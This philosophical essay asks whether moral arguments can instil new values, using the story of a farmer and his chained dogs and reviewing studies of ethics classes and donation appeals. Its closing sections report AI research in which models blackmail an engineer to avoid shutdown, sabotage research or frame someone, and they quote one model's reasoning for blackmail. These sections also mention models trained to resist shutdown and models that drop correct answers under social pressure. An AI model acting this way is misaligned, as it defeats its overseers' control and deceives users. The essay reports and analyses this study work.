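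The neighbour could look for something similar in Anders, who treasures what belonged to his grandfather. Suppose his grandfather was proud of his dogs and let them sleep by the stove. Anders might start bringing his own dogs in at night to keep up the custom, get to know them, and a few winters later mind whether they were cold. This seems more likely to work than another argument about cruelty. Anders still wouldn't be an aspirant in Callard's sense unless he also felt that he was missing something and tried to find it, and he is quite content, unlike Jane, who is dissatisfied with herself from the beginning.

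Even if Anders did change, he might not have learned anything. Callard says that nobody can become bad by aspiring, because aspiring is a way of learning about value and nobody can learn something false. A boy who takes up dogfighting might admire the older men, ignore his queasiness and keep going until he relishes it. To him, this may feel much like what Jane does. On Callard's view he isn't aspiring, because dogfighting has no such value for him to learn about. So to tell whether someone is aspiring, we must first decide whether what they are coming to value is valuable. If the dogs' pain matters, Anders could learn that it does, but someone who doubts that it matters will say that the stove and the dogs merely changed his tastes.

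### Choosing to become someone else

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Her main example is having a first child. Someone without children doesn't know what being a parent would be like for her, and she may want different things once she becomes one, so she can't simply work out which choice has the higher expected utility.

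Suppose the neighbour suggests that Anders keep a newborn puppy in the kitchen all winter. He warns Anders that people who do this often can no longer leave any dog out in the cold. We can score each way of life out of ten, first by Anders's present values and then by the values he would have in spring.

| Whose values | Dogs on the chain | Dogs in the house |
|---|---|---|
| Anders now | 8 | 3 |
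| Anders in spring | 2 | 9 |

Anders should refuse the puppy according to his present values but take it according to his later ones. Calculating expected utility doesn't help, because he first has to choose which values to use. He also has no good way to estimate how much utility each option would have under his later values, since he has never cared about a dog and doesn't know what it would be like.

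He could ask people who have made the change, and they would probably say they are glad. But if Gandhi took the pill that made him want to kill people, he might be glad afterward too. People who have changed judge the change by their new values, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the new values are better. Paul suggests that people can choose such an experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. A taste for discovery could give someone a reason to take the puppy, but it would be an equally good reason to try dogfighting.

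According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption behind this problem that people deliberate, make a simple decision to be changed, and then let the change unfold by itself. Thomason, in a review also called *Aspiration*, explains that for Callard the moment when someone says "let's go for it" comes in the middle of a longer process. A couple deciding to have a baby may have spent years looking after nieces and talking to friends with children, so they already understand something of what they are choosing.

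This makes Paul's problem less severe when a change can be gradual. Anders could keep the puppy for a weekend and then decide about the week. But small steps don't guarantee a good outcome, because he might approve of each one by the values he had at the time and still become someone his earlier self would have despised. Some changes also can't be tried out first, such as the one brought on by the night Anders spent outside with a broken hip.

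### Blame

The neighbour might lose patience and blame Anders. On Williams's view this seems unfair, since Anders may have had no reason to unchain the dogs. But in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (collected 1995), Williams suggested that blame can work proleptically, meaning that treating someone as if he already had a reason can help give him one. Tsai (2017), in *Respect and the Efficacy of Blame*, describes this as a useful fiction that recruits people into the moral community.

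The fiction works through a person's wish to be respected by people he respects. Suppose Anders cares nothing for dogs and keeps his chained outside, but thinks highly of his neighbour. When the neighbour says, "How could you leave them out there?", Anders is ashamed and unchains the dogs to win back the neighbour's good opinion. If he goes on trying to deserve it, he may start to notice what the neighbour notices, and eventually care about the dogs themselves. He would then have the reason that the neighbour spoke as if he already had.

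Tsai distinguishes four kinds of people we might blame: those who care a lot about the moral considerations at issue, those who care somewhat, those who hardly care about these but do care what others think of them, and those who care about neither. Williams's mechanism is most useful for the third kind. It cannot work on the fourth, and it will also fail if Anders wants respect only from men who chain their dogs. A machine that wants only paperclips might apologise if that kept its factory open, but only so that it could keep making paperclips.

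Even when blame works, it may not work by giving people good reasons. Tsai says that blame often succeeds only if the person blamed comes to see it as justified, which distinguishes it from training an animal with punishments. But he argues that people's willingness to see blame as justified can itself depend on respect, vanity or fear. When the moral outlooks of the blamer and the person blamed are very far apart, he thinks, successful blame begins to resemble manipulation and coercion.

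In *Properly Proleptic Blame*, Bagley (2017) tries to say when this kind of blame is appropriate. If correct reasoning from Anders's own attitudes would lead him to unchain the dogs, he has only made a mistake, and hostility seems unnecessary. If it couldn't lead him there, angrily demanding that he see the point is futile. Bagley thinks that often neither is true, because sound reasoning from a person's attitudes could lead to several different conclusions. Blame can then push the person towards one of them.

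Bagley illustrates this with a scene from E. M. Forster's *Howards End*. Henry Wilcox, who was unfaithful to his first wife, won't let his second wife's sister spend one night in his house because she has had a lover. His wife, Margaret, seizes his hands and furiously demands that he recognize he has done the same thing. Henry accuses her of blackmail. Margaret lets go of his hands, stops being angry and soon prepares to leave him. On Bagley's account, her anger made sense while she could hope that Henry would see the connection.

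If Henry had seen it, he would have reached his new view by sound reasoning, although sound reasoning could also have led him elsewhere. His change would have been somewhere between rationally required and merely caused. But a person can change this way only if their existing attitudes provide a route to the new concern. Henry already had firm opinions about infidelity, which Margaret could turn against him. Anders, as first described, has no comparable opinions about dogs.

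### Would the desire survive the facts?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed a test that excludes the influences on which blame depends. He called it cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, a person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Nobody may influence the person through prestige, rewards, punishments, evaluative words such as "cruel", or an artificially induced mood. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or be produced by it, and irrational if it wouldn't survive.

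Brandt applies the test to final values. Suppose Anders spends thirty evenings watching a film of his dogs shivering while a vet explains what is happening in their bodies. If he would come to want them warm, that desire is rational for him by Brandt's test, even if he never sees the film. In that case, facts alone would give him a new final value. If he would still feel nothing after all thirty showings, his indifference is also rational by the test.

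Sennett objects that a desire can pass Brandt's test simply because it resists change. A compulsive eater may know exactly what his eating is doing to him and still want to eat. An alcoholic's craving may survive the loss of his job, family and friends. Brandt accepted that desires learned firmly in early life might resist any amount of information and so count as rational. Sennett prefers to distinguish desires that the facts weaken, desires that they create or strengthen, and desires that they don't affect. He suggests calling the last group non-rational, since reason seems to have had nothing to do with them.

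The test can also go wrong when a desire changes. A man who starts work in an abattoir may pity the animals at first, then feel nothing after watching ten thousand of them die. Full and repeated exposure to the facts has removed his pity, but it doesn't follow that the pity was a mistake. Brandt could say that the man has gone numb and that numbness isn't a proper response to information, but then Brandt would need a standard for which responses are proper. As Sennett points out, Brandt asks only how a person would respond to the facts, not how they should.

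*Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter from the Adrian Piper Research Archive, argues that Brandt's procedure already assumes that analysis and reflection are worth more than spontaneous feeling. The chapter accepts this assumption as a condition of any rational discussion, but adds that applying one criterion to everybody doesn't make the desires that pass it any more objectively valid. The neighbour could still use Brandt's test to find out whether showing Anders the facts could work, but not whether Anders ought to care.

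### New situations and old concerns

Some writers on AI alignment argue that people have to acquire new values in order to function. Human minds are too limited to represent in advance everything that might happen, and people keep encountering things they have never considered, such as reliable contraception or space travel. They can't already have an attitude to something they had no way of representing, so they must form one to deal with it, and this changes their values.

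One could object that the new attitude was latent in the old ones. Supporters of the argument reply with the example of a child who hates all violence. She might grow up to be a pacifist, or she might come to favour a strong state that keeps the peace by force. If her early feelings could have developed either way, they didn't already contain the attitude she ended up with. One can always invent some deeper value that stayed fixed, such as a desire for pleasure, but a theory that can explain any change this way doesn't help predict what she will come to care about.

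This is a good argument that human values aren't fixed. It doesn't show that people change them for good reasons, because the child might become a pacifist just by spending time with pacifists. It also applies much less to an agent whose goal already covers every case. The agent that values only paperclips can meet a dolphin for the first time and know at once that it doesn't value it, because a dolphin contains no paperclips. The agent might need to extend its goal to decide whether a borderline case, such as a bent wire a thousandth of a millimetre long, counts as a paperclip, but neither answer would bring it closer to caring about the dolphin.

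Anders is more flexible than that, since he cares about his farm, his family's history and perhaps his neighbour's respect, and any of these might lead him to value something new. Still, people usually extend their concerns to new things through some likeness to what they already care about. If Anders moved north and took over a team of sledge dogs, he would have to form an attitude to them, and could do so by working out what they cost to feed and how much they could pull.

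## What happens when moral arguments are put to people and to AI models?

Suppose the neighbour gives up on Anders and runs an evening class on animal ethics for a hundred other dog owners in the valley. A month later, twenty more of them let their dogs sleep indoors. His arguments may have given these owners a new concern. Or they may have cared about their dogs' pain all along, and only learned from the class how much the cold hurts dogs. They may also have noticed that everyone else in the room disapproved of chains.

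Researchers could partly separate these explanations. If the owners joined new facts to an old concern, a leaflet about frostbite should work about as well as the class. If they gave in to social pressure, the effect should shrink when nobody is watching. Owners who had gained a new final value should go on helping dogs in private, in situations the class didn't cover, and even when they have to give something up. The best evidence would come from people who, like Anders, showed no concern for animals at the start. Even then, a Humean could say that the class had activated a dormant desire, as Sinhababu says the film about textile workers did for Roberta. Most experiments measure only whether behaviour changes, so researchers can't use them to tell these explanations apart.

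### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether an ordinary philosophy class changes how students behave outside class. Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected students who studied the ethics of eating meat to buy less meat, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

In 2017, researchers divided 1,332 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read a ten-page article by James Rachels and discussed it for fifty minutes. Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify causing the suffering involved in factory farming. These students could also watch an eleven-minute campaign film with footage from factory farms. The other group studied the ethics of giving to charity. The researchers then obtained records of 13,642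 purchases at campus restaurants by 495 of the students, who didn't know that anyone would examine their purchases.

Among purchases of at least $4.99, which leaves out most snacks, the share containing meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group. The first group gave up roughly one meat purchase in eight, and the effect seems to have lasted at least several weeks. The researchers found only one student who clearly seemed to have become a vegetarian.

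The students' opinions changed too. About a week after the class, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. But students' opinions barely predicted what they bought. The correlation was −0.13, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 a perfect one. So the class may have changed what students bought partly by some means other than changing their opinions.

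The teaching assistants may have influenced the students, since all those who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians and some told their students so. The film might also have caused most of the effect. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) examined both possibilities with 730 students who took courses in 2019. All of them read Rachels and discussed his argument, but only about half saw the film, and most of their teaching assistants ate meat. The researchers had purchase records for 113 of these students and compared those students with 226 who weren't taking the courses.

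| Group | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, studied meat and saw the film | 51% | 37% |
| 2019, studied meat without the film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

The teaching assistants' diets made no detectable difference to what students bought. The film's effect is harder to assess. Students who didn't see it changed their opinions at least as much as those who did, but the fall in the share of their larger purchases that contained meat was small enough to be chance. Across purchases of every size, the share with meat fell from 30 to 21 per cent among students who saw the film and from 30 to 25 per cent among those who didn't, and the latter fall was barely statistically significant. So reading and discussion probably had some effect on their own, but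 the evidence is weak.

Social pressure affected some of what the students did. At the end of each discussion, the teaching assistant left the room and the students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 per cent pledged, but the figure ranged from 5 per cent in one room to 79 per cent in another. One teaching assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. The students' purchases are better evidence of private motivation, although friends often eat together and may influence what each other buys.

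Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the pandemic closed the restaurants. They describe an experiment by Andrew Jalil and colleagues that lasted a full academic year. Economics students at Occidental College heard about the effects of meat on the climate and on their own health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its starting level. The students may not have acquired a new final value, since anyone who wants to stay healthy already has a motive to act on news about health.

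A more recent experiment found a much larger immediate effect. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, showed British students a video about the environmental effects of farming animals. Of those who watched it, 72.7 per cent chose a meat-free meal, against 29.4 per cent of those who saw an unrelated video. This supports the finding that information can change what people eat. But the students watched the video for the researchers, so social pressure may well have affected their choices. The video also presented environmental information rather than a philosophical argument about animals.

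None of this shows that students who had cared nothing for animals began to care. Rachels's argument starts from animal suffering, which most people already mind to some extent. In the 2019 courses, 37 per cent of students agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical before they had studied the question. The class may have led students to apply a concern they already had for their pets to the animals they ate. The researchers also report averages, and a modest average fall could occur even if many students did not change at all. To learn about people like Anders, they would need to identify students with no concern for animals before the class and follow them separately.

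### People who argue about ethics for a living

If moral argument made people behave better, we might expect professional ethicists to behave unusually well. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors on many measures and found that the ethicists behaved no better. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the measures included giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers, stealing library books and, in 1930s Germany, joining the Nazi party.

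Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it at about the same rate. They appear to have accepted the arguments without changing what they ate.

These comparisons aren't experiments, because professors chose their own subjects. People who find it hard to behave well might be drawn to ethics, and might have behaved worse without it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest two ways to reconcile the findings about professors with those about students. Ethicists may model their behaviour on that of colleagues who don't specialise in ethics, so their opinions change but their behaviour doesn't. Or, as the philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested, philosophy may have had its full effect on them when they were undergraduates. If so, we would still expect ethicists to behave better than professors who never studied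 philosophy, unless the early changes wore off.

### Arguments for giving money away

A simpler experiment is to give each participant a short text and measure how much money that person donates. Schwitzgebel recalls that he, Chris McVey and Joshua May tried several times to write an argument that would raise donations, and failed. Moving stories about rescued children did raise donations. He and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then offered a $1,000 prize, half of it for charity, to anyone who could write an argument that worked.

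Ninety people or teams submitted an argument to the contest. In the winning entry, Matthew Lindauer and Peter Singer wrote that $25 could save a child in a poor country from going blind, and asked readers how much they would give to save their own child's sight. *Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving*, which Schwitzgebel wrote with Kirstan Brodie, Jason Nemirow and Cushman, describes an experiment in which 2,161 online participants read either a control text or one of five arguments. Those who read an argument gave about $1 more on average. The researchers had picked the five arguments they thought most likely to succeed, so a typical argument would probably increase donations by less.

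*Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May 2022) reports four experiments that compared arguments with a story about a child whom donations had helped. In most of the experiments, participants had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and could give some of it away. Every version with the story raised donations, by about $1, but only some of the arguments did. A text's effect seemed to depend on whether it absorbed readers and engaged their emotions and imagination. Williams counted vivid imagination as part of deliberation, so he wouldn't have to treat a story's influence as irrational.

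*Comparing the effect of rational and emotional appeals on donation behavior* (Lindauer, Mayorga and colleagues, 2020) used a version of Singer's best-known argument. Most people think they should save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, so people should also save children far away. The researchers added to this argument that evolution may explain why nearby victims move us more. They analysed answers from 975 American adults, each of whom had a chance to win $100 and said beforehand how much of it they would donate.

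Participants who read the argument pledged an average of $41.83, and those who read no appeal pledged $35.66. Those who read an emotional appeal with a photograph of a child pledged $45.51, which wasn't significantly different from the argument group. But the evidence for the argument's effect is fairly weak. The researchers used a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. Under the more usual two-tailed test, the result of their main analysis would not have been significant at the conventional threshold. The comparison group also read nothing, so any text about poor children might have raised pledges.

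People who read the argument reported about as much sympathy and responsibility for children in severe poverty as people who had read nothing. This fits the Humean view that the readers drew on concern they already had. Singer designed his argument to draw on such concern by asking people to treat distant children as they would treat one in front of them. The argument can be good and still not persuade someone who would let a child drown in a pond in front of them.

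Moral arguments can also backfire. In the 2017 classes at Riverside, the charity group read an article in which Singer argues that people should give money to save lives rather than spend it on luxuries. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined than the other students to say they planned to avoid expensive luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that some resented the challenge, or that they saw more clearly what they would have to give up. If the second explanation is right, these students understood the argument better than the other group but were less willing to act on it.

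### Training a model with reasons

When developers train a language model on an example, they adjust the numbers inside it so that it becomes more likely to produce similar text, and nobody can change a student this way. In an ordinary conversation those numbers stay fixed, and the user's words influence the replies only as part of the text the model is working from. A conversation is therefore more like the neighbour's talk with Anders than training is.

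*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic changed the training of its Claude models after AI models sometimes behaved very badly in tests that used fictional dilemmas. In one test, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and has the chance to blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did something like this in 22 per cent of trials.

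The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then used examples in which the assistant behaved equally well but was more likely to discuss its values and explain why it wouldn't do the harmful thing. With the best set of these, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

A third set of examples was much less like the tests. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the model doesn't have to resist any temptation itself. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like examples, which had cut the rate to about 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader check for bad behaviour. This is good evidence that it had learned something more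 general than how to pass one kind of test.

What it learned is less clear. In the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without that step the rate was 19 per cent. But rewriting could improve many things besides the reasons in the answers, such as care, tone and honesty about uncertainty. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

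Smaller experiments help separate the effect of giving a model reasons from the effect of those reasons being good. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compares training small models on a behaviour with training them on the reason for it, and reports that training on the reason makes the behaviour generalise better. The behaviours were putting the final answer in a box, showing concern for animal welfare and resisting being shut down. The first is not a moral insight, and most developers would be alarmed by the third. If reasons help all three generalise, they are an effective way to teach a model a behaviour, whether or not the behaviour is good.

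Training can also have broad effects without giving a model reasons. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a model for honesty, fairness, caution and similar traits in a small part of its training. It then outperformed a comparable model on 44 of 53 tests of good behaviour that differed from the training. When the researchers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. They also note that bad behaviour can spread in the same way. Models that other researchers had trained to write insecure computer code began to give harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

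Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured the effect on 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Measurements of activity inside the model as it applied the values predicted this much better, with a correlation of 0.45. The effects of training therefore don't seem to follow the wording of the values in any simple way. We might expect training on one value to strengthen others with similar meanings if models extended their values by thinking through what they meant. However, the comparison of descriptions was crude, and a better measure of meaning might have predicted more.

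Training therefore resembles upbringing more than argument. The developers adjust the model until it produces text containing a reason, rather than presenting the reason and waiting for the model to agree, and they could do the same with a terrible reason. Training also isn't much like the electrode that gave a man a taste for Johnny Cash, because the content of the examples affects how the model behaves in new situations. McDowell thought upbringing could teach people to see reasons that were there all along. We would expect lower rates of blackmail if training had taught Claude to see such reasons, but also if Claude had only learned to play a better character.

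Some of Anthropic's results suggest the second possibility. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about the constitution also answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think". This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and better-behaved model. The gap resembles Hare's "inverted commas" use of moral words, in which someone reports a standard without adopting it. It may be smaller in the more capable models that Anthropic and others have released since.

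### Pressing a model in conversation

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models change their answers more readily when the change is an improvement. They gave nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then added that experts or most people favoured one of them. The favoured answer was sometimes the one the test's designers counted as correct and sometimes the other one.

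| Type of question | Wrong answers changed to right | Right answers changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.2% | 31.8% |
| Moral | 36.8% | 37.1% |

On factual questions, models gave in to pressure somewhat more often when doing so improved their answer, and more capable models were generally better at telling when it would. On moral questions, models gave in equally often to good and bad pressure. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised both rates to about 51 per cent, while telling the models to judge independently lowered both to about 17 per cent. Neither instruction made the models noticeably better at distinguishing good pressure from bad.

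This apparently serious failing is hard to interpret because the models got only 50.3 per cent of the moral questions right before any pressure, about what they would have scored by tossing a coin. A model that can't tell which answer is right can't give in only when it is pushed towards the right one. Even GPT-4o, the best of the nine at resisting false claims about facts, scored 48.6 per cent. The models may know very little about morality, or the way the questions were put may have hidden what they knew. All nine are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

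In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) found a more basic kind of instability in three small models. They asked each model about the same situation in different ways while keeping to one moral theory, such as utilitarianism, then translated the answers into formal logic to look for contradictions. Some scenarios produced almost no contradictions, but in the worst case 78 per cent of the comparisons produced one. Some of the rewordings changed the moral emphasis slightly, so a careful person might also have changed their answer. But if a model's answer depends this much on the wording, a new answer after an argument is poor evidence that the argument persuaded it.

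Models can also become better at reasoning about principles without adopting any. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, trained five models to draft an answer, criticise it against whatever principles the user's organisation had supplied, and revise it. The models followed principles they had never seen in training much better than models that had only received those principles as instructions. A good lawyer can similarly apply the law of a country whose values the lawyer doesn't share.

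The most informative experiment for Anders's question would be harder to run. Researchers would give a model a good argument for one moral conclusion and an equally fluent bad argument for the opposite one, then see which argument changed the model's behavior in unrelated tasks, when nothing in the text reminded it of the argument. Kim and Flanigan deliberately gave their models no arguments and told them only that other people agreed or disagreed.

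### Which theories could these results test?

Some psychologists think that moral reasoning mostly justifies conclusions people have already reached in other ways. The change in the students at Riverside is evidence against the view that it does only this, although the experiments don't show how much of the change was due to reasoning. The results don't count against the Humean theory of motivation, because the students and donors probably had some relevant concern to begin with. The theory would be harder to defend if people with no such concern, and none of the feelings that Sinhababu associates with desire, began to act differently after an argument.

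The ethicists who condemn meat and eat it anyway don't refute most versions of judgement internalism, the view that a moral judgement brings some motivation to act on it. Most internalists allow that another desire, such as a liking for bacon, can outweigh that motivation. What someone buys doesn't show how reluctant they were to buy it.

Universalist moral internalism faces a more direct challenge from the models. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues quote, a model writes that using an engineer's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but decides to do it because being shut down would end its ability to pursue its goal. The orthogonality thesis implies that this is possible. A universalist can answer that the model didn't understand what was wrong with blackmail and was only repeating what people say about it. The tests don't rule this out, but the answer becomes less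 convincing as models get better at explaining why acts like blackmail are wrong.

Experiments like these can't settle the dispute over what gives people reasons. Korsgaard never claimed that everyone acts on the commitments she finds in agency, so students who ignore an argument are not evidence against her. Williams and Parfit could agree about what students bought at the campus restaurants and still disagree about whether a student who didn't care about chickens had any reason to stop buying chicken.
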